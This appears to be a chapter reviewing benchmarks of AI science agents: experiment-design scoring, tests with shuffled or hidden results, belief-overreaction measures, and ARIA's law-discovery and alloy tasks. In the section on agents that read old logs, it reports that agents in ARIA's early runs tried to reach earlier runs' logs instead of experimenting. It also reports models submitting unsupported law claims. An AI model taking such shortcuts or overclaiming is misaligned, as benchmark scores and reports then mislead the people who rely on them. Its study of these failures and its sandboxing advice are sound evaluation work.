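The third environment, by Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, adds a score for the choice of experiments. It has ten environments, with tasks such as locating a hidden signal source or predicting how populations of predators and prey change. Each one is a probability model with hidden parameters θ, so a program can calculate how much an experiment d should reveal about them. This quantity is the expected information gain:

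EIG(d) = E over y of [ H(p(θ)) − H(p(θ | y, d)) ]

p(θ) is the probability of each possible value of θ before the experiment, and p(θ | y, d) is its probability after result y. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For possibilities with probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. E is the average over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

In the puzzle with one contaminated sample among 32, each sample is equally likely to be the contaminated one, so the entropy is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Testing a pool of 16 samples leaves 16 candidates whatever the result, which is 4 bits, so the expected gain is 1 bit. Testing a single sample finds the contaminated one with probability 1/32, leaving 0 bits. With probability 31/32 it rules out only that sample, leaving log₂ 31, or about 4.95 bits. The expected gain is therefore 5 − (31/32 × 4.95), or about 0.2 bits, a fifth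 of the gain from pooling.

Most of the environments have no exact formula for this average, so Gandhi and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw a random value of θ, simulate a result, and divide the probability of that result under the drawn value by its average probability under many other random values. The estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio over many repetitions. For the pool of 16, the result has probability 1 given the true sample and 1/2 on average, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is again 1 bit.

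Unlike expected improvement, expected information gain can favour an experiment with no chance of a record yield.

An agent's regret is the gap between the information gain of its experiment and that of the best of 100 random experiments. Among six models from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4o had the lowest regret. Qwen2.5-32B had a higher regret despite predicting well in some environments, so good predictions didn't always come with good experiments. The calculation is limited because it takes the true form of the environment's model as given. An agent that doesn't know whether a population levels off may sensibly run an experiment to find out, but it will score badly if that experiment gives little information about the parameters.

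BoxingGym also tests how well agents explain their findings. After ten experiments, the agent writes a short explanation for a "novice", a copy of GPT-4o that has to make predictions without running any experiments. The novices predicted less accurately than the agents that ran them. Background information often did not help the agents. Some, for example, assumed that a signal faded evenly around the centre of the map and kept that assumption as new data came in.

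Two of the ten environments use a language model to help simulate human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a later study that used BoxingGym, left out these two environments because they test for the language model's preferences instead of a hidden mechanism.

### Longer tasks with scientific tools

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use scientific software over many steps. It has 1,780 tools, including programs that calculate molecular properties and search databases. The 259 tasks come from existing question sets such as GPQA, so the agent has no unknown system to discover. The tools return calculated values and error messages, and the agent passes a task only if it answers every part correctly.

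| Model | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 50.0% | 43.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47.4% | 28.0% | 16.4% |

In the abstract of the conference version of *SciAgentGym*, GPT-5's score falls more steeply, from 60.6% to 30.9%. Some decline is expected, because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. Scores are also low overall by design, because the team discarded tasks on which four leading models, including GPT-5, averaged more than 50%.

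SciAgentGym also gives some evidence on how often agents repair their errors. Claude Sonnet 4 took a correct action immediately after a mistake in 9% to 63% of cases, depending on the stage of the task. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, the rate fell from 29% early in the task to 10% later. In one run, a version of this model repeated the same two stress calculations from the seventh round until it reached the 50-round limit. The software reported most of the agents' mistakes, but it would not report a false conclusion drawn from an experiment.

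### What the simulations leave out

In SciGym, DiscoveryWorld and BoxingGym, experiments give immediate results and cost almost nothing. A SciGym agent can start the enzyme reaction from pure complex in a single round. A biochemist would first have to obtain the complex, which might take days, and might be unable to keep it from breaking up before measuring it. BoxingGym limits the number of experiments, but Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores resource constraints. An agent therefore has no reason to choose a cheap, rough experiment over an expensive, accurate one, or to plan other work while it waits. A badly chosen experiment in SciGym wastes a round but does no lasting damage, because each experiment starts from a fresh copy of the system. Other tests include delayed results and experiments that an agent can't undo.

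SciGym's data are also unusually clean and complete. In the enzyme example, the agent could work out what the complex was made of because two sums stayed exactly constant. If the readings were noisy, or the complex couldn't be measured, the agent would need repeated experiments and might still be unable to narrow the possible mechanisms to one. The agent is also given a full list of substances and a fixed set of experiments, whereas a biologist may not know that an important protein is present and may have to invent a way to measure it.

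Prior knowledge can also help an agent restore a SciGym network. Duan and colleagues shuffled the parts of each model and replaced its internal labels with random codes but kept the names of the substances, so an agent that recognises a published pathway could fill in some reactions from memory. Some other tests reduce this risk by using invented laws of nature.

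## Whether agents use their results: shuffled outcomes and hidden names

An agent can run experiments, read the results and still choose every next step from memory. For example, a language model that already knows which genes affect immune cells can keep naming good candidates without using its earlier results, so a good score doesn't show that it learned from them. Researchers have two main ways to test whether it did. They can give the agent false results and see whether its score falls, or hide the names of the things it is testing so that it can't draw on what it has read about them.

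### False results in gene screens

Most tests that give agents false results use gene screens. In a gene screen, biologists switch off one gene at a time in cells and measure an effect, such as how much of an immune signalling protein the cells make. A gene with a large enough effect is a hit. Testing all roughly 20,000 human genes is often too expensive, so the agent's task is to find as many hits as possible in a few rounds.

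*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gave this task to a language model. After each round, the harness adds the results to the prompt and the model names the next batch of genes. Across six datasets, the agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation methods. That figure doesn't show whether the advantage came from using the results or from the model's prior knowledge of genes.

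Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether an agent uses its results. They used recorded data from five screens, so that a program could look up the result for any gene. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds. It saw the true results in one arm of the experiment, while in the other the harness randomly re-paired genes and outcomes before showing them. Suppose gene A is a hit that scored 0.8 and gene B is a miss that scored 0.1. After the shuffle, the agent might read that B scored 0.8 and A scored 0.1. The history still contains the same genes and scores, but it no longer carries any information about which genes matter. An agent that learns from its results should therefore find fewer real hits when they are shuffled.

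Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The table gives the average number of real hits over five runs, with random picking for comparison:

| Screen | Hits available | True results | Shuffled results | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 654 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23.8 |
| IFNG | 920 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 26.0 |
| Carnevale | 943 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Sanchez | 924 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 924 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 |

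Across the five screens, the agent averaged 53.1 hits with true results and 54.1 with shuffled ones. Two small models also averaged slightly more hits with shuffled results. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.5 with true results and 39.1 with shuffled ones, and Qwen2-7B averaged 27.8 and 30.0.

The evidence from the small models is weak, because a model that does no better than chance with true results has no lead for shuffling to remove. Random picking averages 30.3 hits on these screens, and Qwen2-7B did no better than that even with true results. Neither did Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Sanchez screen. The IL2 and IFNG screens are informative because Claude found more than twice as many hits as random picking and kept that whole lead when its results were shuffled. The lead on those screens must have come almost entirely from prior knowledge.

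A small benefit from the results could still have gone unnoticed. On Sanchez Down, the agent found an average of 5.8 more hits with false results than with true ones, presumably by chance. Variation that large could easily hide a real benefit of three or four hits when each average covers five runs.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that current language models do not use the results in their prompts to design experiments. But the only leading model they tested with shuffled results was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini in other comparisons that did not shuffle the results.

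Equal scores also don't prove that the agent behaved the same way in both arms. It might have followed real leads in one and false leads in the other, picked quite different genes, and ended with about the same number of hits. Gupta and colleagues compared the numbers of hits, not the genes the agent picked.

### Whether classical methods consistently did better

Gupta and colleagues also report that classical methods "consistently outperform" the agents. Their own figures are more mixed. They tried two classical methods: Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process, and linear UCB, which fits a linear model to the results and picks genes by their upper confidence bound. Both methods need an embedding for each gene, a list of numbers arranged so that similar genes have similar lists. In the first comparison, the embeddings were meant to come from the same model that ran the agent. With Llama-3.1-8B,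 the average numbers of hits were:

| Screen | Agent | Linear UCB | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 39.4 | 35 | 147.8 |
| IFNG | 44 | 72 | 23 |
| Carnevale | 32.4 | 38 | 22.2 |
| Sanchez | 23.2 | 39 | 27.6 |
| Sanchez Down | 43.6 | 42 | 30 |

The agent beat linear UCB on two screens and the Gaussian process on three. It beat both on Sanchez Down. With Qwen2-7B, linear UCB beat the agent on all five screens, but the Gaussian process lost to it on two. The paper reports identical Gaussian process figures for Llama and Qwen, although the two models should have supplied different embeddings, so one set may be a copying error.

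Better embeddings strengthen the case for linear UCB. Using embeddings built from data on which genes cancer cells depend on, it found between 51 and 110 hits per screen and beat an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 on all five screens. The Gaussian process beat that agent only on IL2 and did worse than random picking on the other four.

Linear UCB's success also helps interpret the shuffling test. The method starts with no information about which genes affect IL2, so it can learn this only from the results. It found 110 hits on IL2, against 23.8 for random picking, so the results contained a lot of useful information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to turn that information into hits, although it did not have the embeddings that made the pattern easy to find.

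### Newer models

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) repeated the shuffling test with newer models and more runs. They used recorded images of cells in which biologists had switched off one of about 8,000 genes. A gene was a hit if switching it off changed a chosen feature of the images, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The agent tested 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The team repeated this ten times for each of ten features, and added a third arm in which the agent saw no results.

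Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 hits with true results, 20.4 with no results and 18.4 with shuffled results, while random picking found 11.0. On one feature the gap was much larger, with 43.1 hits from true results, 17.0 from none and 12.5 from shuffled ones. When the agent found one hit in a protein complex, a group of proteins that work together, it then tested the genes for the other members. False hits led it to test genes from the wrong groups. Shuffled results were significantly worse than no results on four of the ten features, although the average difference across all ten could be due to chance.

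The harness helped find patterns by listing the most common opening letters among the names of the hits. Genes for related proteins often have names that start with the same letters. The experiment therefore shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and this harness together learned from results. The model might learn less from a plain list.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.8 hits with true results and 20.1 without results, which is not a significant difference. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that models need to reach a certain level of ability before they can learn from results. But about 45% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed when it had results were not among those in the dataset, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. These were real genes, often from sensible families, but the harness replaced them with random ones, so Sonnet 4.5 had little chance to show whether it could learn.

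In Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, the benefit was much smaller. They ran several models on 20 gene screens, again with ten rounds of 100 genes, and hid the outcomes in one arm without replacing them with false ones. Their main score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random picking. The table puts the three studies side by side:

| Study | Model | Measure | True results | No results | Shuffled results |
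|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hits | 53.1 | Not tested | 54.1 |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits | 21.8 | 20.1 | Not tested |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hits | 29.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Times random | 4.71 | 4.38 | Not tested |
| Edwards and colleagues | GLM-5.1 | Times random | 4.00 | 3.65 | Not tested |

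Results raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 44% in the cell-image task, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 8% and GLM-5.1's by 10% in the gene screens. The models, data and prompts differ, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The cell-image data may suit this kind of learning because its hits often fall into families that an agent can recognise by name. On Gupta and colleagues' IL2 screen, an 8% benefit would mean only four or five more hits, too few for five runs to detect reliably.

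In another task, an even newer model showed no benefit from revising its advice as results came in. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to steer a search over protein variants in 36 datasets. The average score, a transformed rank correlation, was 0.590 with these revisions and 0.600 when the model gave advice only once.

Hiding an agent's results measures how much they help it, while shuffling them also exposes the agent to false leads and can reveal whether it trusts its results even when they are misleading. Both controls are cheap when the data already exist. One ten-round run in the cell-image study cost about $1.50, so the shuffled arm of 100 runs cost roughly $150. But recorded data provide clean, immediate results, and Wainrib and colleagues warn that the noise of a real laboratory could shrink the benefit they found.

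### Dividing the work between a model and a search method

If a model knows a lot about genes but makes poor use of results, one solution is to give the second job to something else. Gupta and colleagues built a hybrid called LLMNN, short for "LLM-guided nearest neighbour":

1. The language model names five genes as centres for the search.
2. A program fills the batch of 128 with the untested genes whose embeddings are closest to those centres.
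3. The harness adds the results to the prompt, and the model names five new centres.

The paper prints an example run on IL2, without naming the model. The first batch contained 13 hits. The model wrote that there were 11, described a plan to study the hits' biological pathways, and then named the first five genes on the list of hits, in order, as its new centres. One of them, RPL4, codes for part of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in a cell. The second batch contained more than 50 hits, including over 20 other ribosome genes. The model had done little more than copy the names of hits, but that was enough to find more because the program then searched around them.

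With Claude Sonnet 4, the best version of the hybrid found 179.4 hits on IL2, while the original kind of agent found 65.2 with the same model and a tool for looking up similar genes. Replacing the model's centres with random ones cut the hybrid's hits to 76, so the model's choices mattered too. Linear UCB still beat the best hybrid on three of the five gene screens and two of the three molecule tasks. Gupta and colleagues did not shuffle the hybrid's results, so they can't show how much of its success came from feedback.

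The hybrid scored only 2.39 times random on the 20 screens that Edwards and colleagues used, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Pairing Gemini with AssayFormer, a small neural network, worked better. The team trained AssayFormer on 1,349 earlier screens to learn how results from one set of genes should change the ranking of the rest. Gemini picked the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer picked them for the other seven. Together they scored 5.67, against 4.71 for Gemini alone and 4.83 for AssayFormer alone. Gemini was strongest in the early rounds, when prior knowledge matters most, and AssayFormer improved as results came in.

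### Hiding the names

Akke and colleagues left the results alone and changed what the model knew about the options. Their five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) worked on seven recorded datasets, choosing recipes such as a combination of ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. Each model saw each task in three versions:

| Version | What the model sees | What it can use |
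|---|---|---|
| Full names | The reaction, names such as "X-Phos", and properties such as size | Recall, chemical reasoning and results |
| Generic labels | "A chemical reaction", "ligand_1", and the same properties | Chemical reasoning and results |
| No chemistry | Unrelated categories, such as makes of car and kinds of tree | Results only |

All three versions use the same data, so a difference in performance between the first two shows the effect of recognising particular substances, and a difference between the second and third shows the effect of reasoning about chemical properties. In the third version, the model can only optimise by trying combinations and following the scores.

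The separation is incomplete for three of the seven datasets, which concern chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Models can easily identify amino acids from their properties, so Akke and colleagues kept the amino acids' real names in the second version and removed only the context, such as the name of the protein.

An eighth dataset, of 192 perovskites (a family of crystalline materials), showed that the method can detect memorised answers. When given full names, every model proposed one of the three best candidates in its first batch, before seeing any results. When given generic labels, the models no longer did this. Akke and colleagues took this as evidence of memorisation and dropped the dataset from the main comparison.

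Names can also mislead a model. In one reaction the best ligand is CgMe-PPh, for which Google Scholar returns 13 results, while a search for the popular ligand X-Phos with palladium returns 2,600. GPT-5.4 used CgMe-PPh in 48.5% of its choices when it saw no chemistry, 22.3% with generic labels and 5.6% with full names. Its use of X-Phos rose from 12.3% with no chemistry to 63.3% with full names. In its reasoning it described CgMe-PPh as a risky unknown that might be worth exploring, but it usually left it out. Qwen3.5 showed a similar bias, but the other three models did not.

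Prior knowledge helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Its average benefit was about one batch of experiments, but partly because of this variation, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Models scored about the same with full names as with generic labels, which suggests that they relied more on the listed properties than on recognising substances. With full names, the language models beat the best statistical model on two datasets, but not on average.

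The version without chemistry also gives direct evidence on whether these models use their results. On a scale where random picking scores 0 and the best statistical model scores 1, the five models averaged between 0.63 and 0.77 (95% interval) with no chemistry, and between 0.66 and 0.82 with full names. In the version without chemistry, the models saw only cars and trees, and Akke and colleagues reshuffled these labels for each run, so the models had no useful memory to draw on. They could hardly have scored this high without learning from their results.

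### Measuring how far beliefs move

Using results is not the same as giving them the right weight. One way to check the weight is to follow an agent's beliefs. Let p be the probability that an agent gives to X-Phos being the best ligand. Suppose p starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 after a good yield, and falls back to 0.5 after a bad one. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes:

(0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32

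Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the agent is sure. Here it falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and then returns to 0.25, so the total reduction is zero. Excess movement is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. It is 0.32 here because the agent changed its mind a lot without ending up any more certain. Akke and colleagues add up the squared changes for every option, which doubles all of these figures when there are two options.

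For a rational agent, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. Suppose the agent believes 0.5, and a test will move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The movement is 0.4² = 0.16 either way, and uncertainty falls by 0.25 − 0.09, which is also 0.16. Suppose it reaches 0.9, and a second test will move it to 1 or back to 0.5. If 0.9 was the right belief, these moves must have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average movement is (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.16) = 0.04, and the average fall in uncertainty is 0.09 − (0.2 × 0.25), also 0.04. A rational agent can therefore move from 0.5 to 0.9 and back by chance. Movement indicates overreaction only if it exceeds the reduction in uncertainty on average over many cases. If it is smaller on average, the agent is becoming surer than the evidence justifies, which is called entrenchment.

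The second measure comes from *Martingale Score* (2025). It assumes that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expected new evidence to raise its belief, it should have raised the belief already. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the belief before it, and a rational agent has a slope of zero. If beliefs of 0.9 tend to fall to 0.8 and beliefs of 0.1 tend to rise to 0.2, the slope is (−0.1 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = −0.25. A negative slope indicates overreaction, because the earlier beliefs were too extreme. If beliefs of 0.9 tend to rise to 0.95 and beliefs of 0.1 tend to fall to 0.05, the slope is +0.125, which indicates entrenchment.

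Researchers can't read a language model's beliefs directly, so Akke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge to estimate them from the model's written reasoning. Errors in these estimates look like overreaction. If the true belief stays at 0.5 but the judge's estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the measured movement is 0.02 instead of zero. Akke and colleagues corrected both measures for these errors. For the slope, they used the belief estimate from one step earlier to predict the change, because the error in that earlier estimate doesn't affect the change. They then simulated a perfectly rational agent and added estimation errors. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction, while the corrected slope was 0.002, with an interval that included zero.

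Even after the correction, all five models overreacted in all three versions of the task and on all six datasets where the team could estimate beliefs. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. Earlier research on entrenchment had instead found that in tasks such as forecasting, where a model reasons at length without new data, the model drifts towards what it already believed.

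The correction assumes that the judge's errors are random and average out. But Akke and colleagues also found that the estimated beliefs were overconfident, and couldn't tell whether the judge or the models were responsible. If a model's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the judge scores the 0.6 as 0.9, the correction won't remove the exaggerated increase. As a check, they estimated beliefs from the models' choices and found the same overreaction. Choices can exaggerate beliefs too, since an agent that only slightly prefers X-Phos may put it in every recipe. Both methods show overreaction, but its size is uncertain.

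### Choices close to past trials

An agent that gives recent results too much weight might also propose recipes similar to recent ones. Akke and colleagues measured this with a distance, the fraction of a proposed recipe's parts that differ from the most similar recipe already tried. Changing only the solvent in a five-part recipe gives a distance of 0.2.

The language models stayed closer to past trials than nearly every statistical method in the comparison. With full names, their average distance from past trials was 0.26 to 0.34 lower than that of random picks. A greedy statistical method, which always picks the highest predicted score, was 0.24 to 0.26 lower than random, and one using the upper confidence bound was 0.14 to 0.17 lower. Only directed evolution, which changes one part of the best recipe so far, stayed closer than the language models. Akke and colleagues call the models'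 tendency to stay near past trials "context-stickiness".

In 92% of the reasoning records, the models wrote about exploring, and they usually tried at least one of the values they had said they would explore. But their recipes were no further from past trials when the records mentioned exploration more. A model might try a new solvent and call that exploring, while keeping the other four parts of a familiar recipe. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the models to consider the whole range of options did not change how far they searched.

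To test the cause, Akke and colleagues removed the list of past trials from the prompt. The agent could still learn from the results through a tool that fitted a statistical model to them and recommended candidates. Because they had also switched off the tool's filters, they tested the two changes separately with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the list moved the agents' choices further from past trials, while switching off the filters alone made almost no difference. Some of the shift may reflect the tool's recommendations, since an agent without the list has little other information to use.

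The wider search did not produce detectably better results. With full names, removing only the list lowered the score by between almost nothing and 0.09 on the scale from random picking to the best statistical model. Removing both the list and the filters changed it by between −0.06 and +0.02. Staying close to past trials may help when the best recipe is a small variation on a good one, but seven datasets were too few to show when it helps or hurts.

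### Whether an agent can both ignore and overreact to results

The two findings can both be true of one model on one task. Gupta and colleagues showed only that false results did not lower the number of hits, and an agent can react strongly to results without gaining anything from them. The findings would conflict if the agent had been shown to ignore its results, because an agent that makes the same choices whatever its results are can't also change its mind too much because of them.

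Akke and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Shuffling changes the outcomes but leaves the same genes in the prompt, so it will hardly affect an agent that searches around whatever genes it sees there, whether they are hits or misses. This might explain the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but nobody has tested that. It is also somewhat at odds with the overreaction that Akke and colleagues measured, because an agent whose beliefs change sharply with each result should behave differently when the results are false.

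The explanation doesn't work for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the cell-image task, where the model found 10.9 fewer hits when results were shuffled. Akke and colleagues tested the same model and found that it overreacted. The two findings are consistent, because an agent that trusts each result too much will gain from true results but waste tests on false ones, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the features where it did worse with shuffled results than with none.

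The simplest explanation is that the models differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not measurably benefit from its results in a task where linear UCB benefited a lot. The 2026 models that Akke and colleagues tested do use their results and probably give them too much weight. Across newer models, the benefit ranges from nothing to almost 50% more hits, depending on the task. A more direct test would give a model the same history twice, the second time with the outcomes of a few trials swapped, and count how many of its next choices change. This would measure the model's sensitivity to its results even when the number of hits stays the same.

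## Discovering laws and tuning a recipe: ARIA's paired benchmarks

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, built one agent system, called Albert, and gave it two kinds of task, finding the hidden laws of simulated worlds and tuning a recipe for the best possible material. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe the system in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They wanted to test a common objection to AI in science, that models trained on existing text can only produce simple variations on rules they have already seen.

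### How Albert works

Albert divides an investigation among five roles, with a language model playing each one:

1. **The Explorer** runs once at the start and uses the instruments to collect some basic observations.
2. **The Theorist** reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
3. **The Director** chooses which hypothesis to test next, or ends the run and submits a theory.
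4. **The Technician** carries out the chosen experiment, with instructions not to change the plan.
5. **The Chronicler** runs only when the records are nearly too long for the model to read at once, and condenses the older ones into a summary.

The Theorist, Director and Technician repeat their steps until the Director submits a theory. After 24 hours, the Director must submit the best one so far. Each world has three to six simulated instruments, which act on the world, measure it or do both.

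Because the roles are separate, researchers can often tell whether a run failed because the Theorist never proposed the right idea, the Director chose an uninformative experiment or the Chronicler left out an important result. Every model runs in the same harness, so differences in score come mostly from the models. However, the division of roles may suit some models better than others.

### Finding the rules of five worlds

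The five worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules, which Rowstron and Chadha invented so that experiments would give very different results than they would on Earth. Gemini and GPT models judged each submitted theory by counting the rules it got exactly right. The judges agreed on every run, and people checked many of the results. A model's score for each world is the number of correct rules in the best of its three runs.

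| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. No model found all the rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores rose sharply over the six months before the report came out in June 2026. ARIA's *AI in Science* page lists no later results, so these figures don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

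Taking the best of three runs raises the scores and hides how reliable a model is. Suppose a model finds all five rules in a third of its runs and two in the others. It averages three rules per run, but its best-of-three score will average 4.1.

The scoring also doesn't penalize false rules. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge that a model that reports three right rules and two invented ones can score the same as one that reports only the three right rules. They would like to add penalties in future versions. For now, an agent gets the best score by listing every rule that seems plausible.

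Checking for false claims can change a benchmark's results a lot. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongChang, a test that includes such a check. A model explores a simulated room of balls and boxes where one physical law differs from the real one. In one room, two balls rise together whenever they are close. A report counts as a discovery only if the law is correct and the recorded experiments support every claim. GPT-6 Astra identified the law correctly in 19.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 16.7%, so their scores would be nearly equal if only the law had to be correct. But 97.6% of Astra's reports passed the evidence check and none of Claude's did. Astra's discovery rate was therefore 16.7%, while Claude and the ten other models scored zero. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which comes from the same company as Astra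 and may have favoured its style of report.

Yang and colleagues also included a room with ordinary physics and no altered law to find. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this room because they claimed a false law or gave an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after a push. The ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

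### Invented laws as a guard against recall

A model can't recall a newly invented law, so it has to learn the law from experiments. Prior knowledge can still help, though, and it helps more when the law resembles a known one. If gravity in a test world weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, a model can start from the familiar formula and change only the exponent.

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to make that harder in *DiscoverPhysics*. Their 22 worlds have features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and a force that periodically reverses direction. The agent releases test particles, observes their paths and submits both an explanation and a program that predicts new paths. It passes a world only if both are good enough. Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% in at least one of five attempts.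 The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 21.7% and 36.4%. Both models consistently failed on worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles.

Even when the laws are invented, a model can use what it knows about mathematics and what laws usually look like. People also designed these worlds, so solving them shows that a model can find an unfamiliar rule, but not that it can invent a concept no person has thought of. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that if language models help build the worlds, the rules may be easy for language models to guess.

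Prior knowledge can also lower a score, because a model may waste experiments testing rules that hold only on Earth. A low score could mean the model is bad at experimenting or slow to give up ordinary assumptions. Running the same model in a matching world with ordinary rules would help distinguish these explanations.

Albert also has an advantage that a scientist may lack, since being asked to find rules implies that there are some. LongChang's models receive no research task and have to notice unprompted that something is odd. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%.

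ARIA's rules are secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't check how unusual the rules are or whether the judges counted them correctly. Wiemann and colleagues compromise by publishing 11 of their worlds and keeping the other 11 private.

### Agents that read old logs

Even if a benchmark's answers are kept out of the training data, an agent may still find them in files it can open. In ARIA's early runs, agents could sometimes see logs of previous attempts or shared working folders, and some tried to read them instead of running new experiments to discover the rules.

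Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as morally cheating, since old logs are useful evidence for an agent trying to solve a problem. But it would spoil the benchmark, because a later model could use rules that another model discovered, and three runs that share findings are no longer separate attempts.

The designers responded by isolating each run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and restricting what the agent could remember. They recommend that benchmarks keep trials separate, state what information is available, and record which experiment each observation came from. They also recommend assuming that agents will look for shortcuts.

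### Tuning a recipe of 40 compounds

In the Alloy benchmark, a recipe is a list of 40 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each base compound. The compounds interact in unexpected ways. Each experiment returns estimates of the material's conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and corrosion resistance. The agent has to find a recipe that scores well on a hidden measure of quality, with a maximum of 100. Each experiment after the first 15 lowers the final score by a fixed amount.

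The budget is too small for a thorough search. Even if each compound could only be included or left out, there would be more than a trillion recipes. Testing one starting recipe and then changing each compound once would take 41 experiments, 26 of them charged.

The readings also contain random noise, while the final score uses the recipe's true quality. Suppose ten recipes all have a true quality of 70, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten readings will be about 78 on average, so an agent that trusts it will overestimate the recipe's quality by about eight points. Testing the recipe again would reveal this, but might use up another experiment.

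Rowstron and Chadha tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 50 runs for each model and configuration. For comparison, they used a coding tool to write an optimiser specifically for this problem. It has no language model proposing ideas, and its designers understood the task before they wrote it. Rowstron and Chadha don't suggest that such a program is always the right choice. In real research, the instruments, constraints and even the goal may change, and a fixed program may not be able to adapt.

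### What code and memory added

The team compared four versions of Albert on the alloy task:

| Configuration | What Albert can do |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Call the instruments directly |
| Code | Also write and run Python programs |
| Memory | Call the instruments and read advice from its earlier runs |
| Memory and code | All of the above |

A filter removed exact recipe values from the memory, so the memory could pass on only general advice, such as retesting promising results. Writing and running a program used as much of the budget as one experiment.

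According to ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), the additions brought "almost no automatic benefit". One reason is that the models used code very differently. With code, Gemini 3.1 produced the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. The first 15 were free, so Gemini 3.1 was charged for roughly 144 and GPT-5.4 for 20. The Gemini models often wrote large search programs that generated huge numbers of candidate recipes, and many of these programs ran out of time or memory.

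The GPT models more often wrote small programs that tested variations on the best recipe so far. In one run with memory and code, GPT-5.4 used its free experiments to find a promising region and then tested four recipes there. A larger program timed out, so the model cut it to two recipes. That step improved the material a lot, and the model submitted its answer after only 21 experiments.

The memory results warrant some caution because the 50 runs are not independent. Each run can change the advice that later runs receive, so one piece of bad early advice could affect many of them.

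The comparison also covers only the alloy task, so it doesn't show whether code or memory helps an agent discover laws. Being able to build measuring devices, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform, can help. In LongChang, GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate was 16.7% when it could build its own devices and 4.8% when it could not.

### What the pairing can and cannot show

The two benchmarks illustrate the difference between numerical optimisation and domain reasoning. A program that explains nothing can still submit a good alloy but would score zero on law discovery. The short ARIA summary describes the alloy task as working out the rules for mixing compounds, but the score depends only on the material's quality and the number of experiments.

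Comparing a model's results on the two tasks is harder, because much more than the goal changes:

| | Law discovery | Alloy |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A theory of the world | One recipe |
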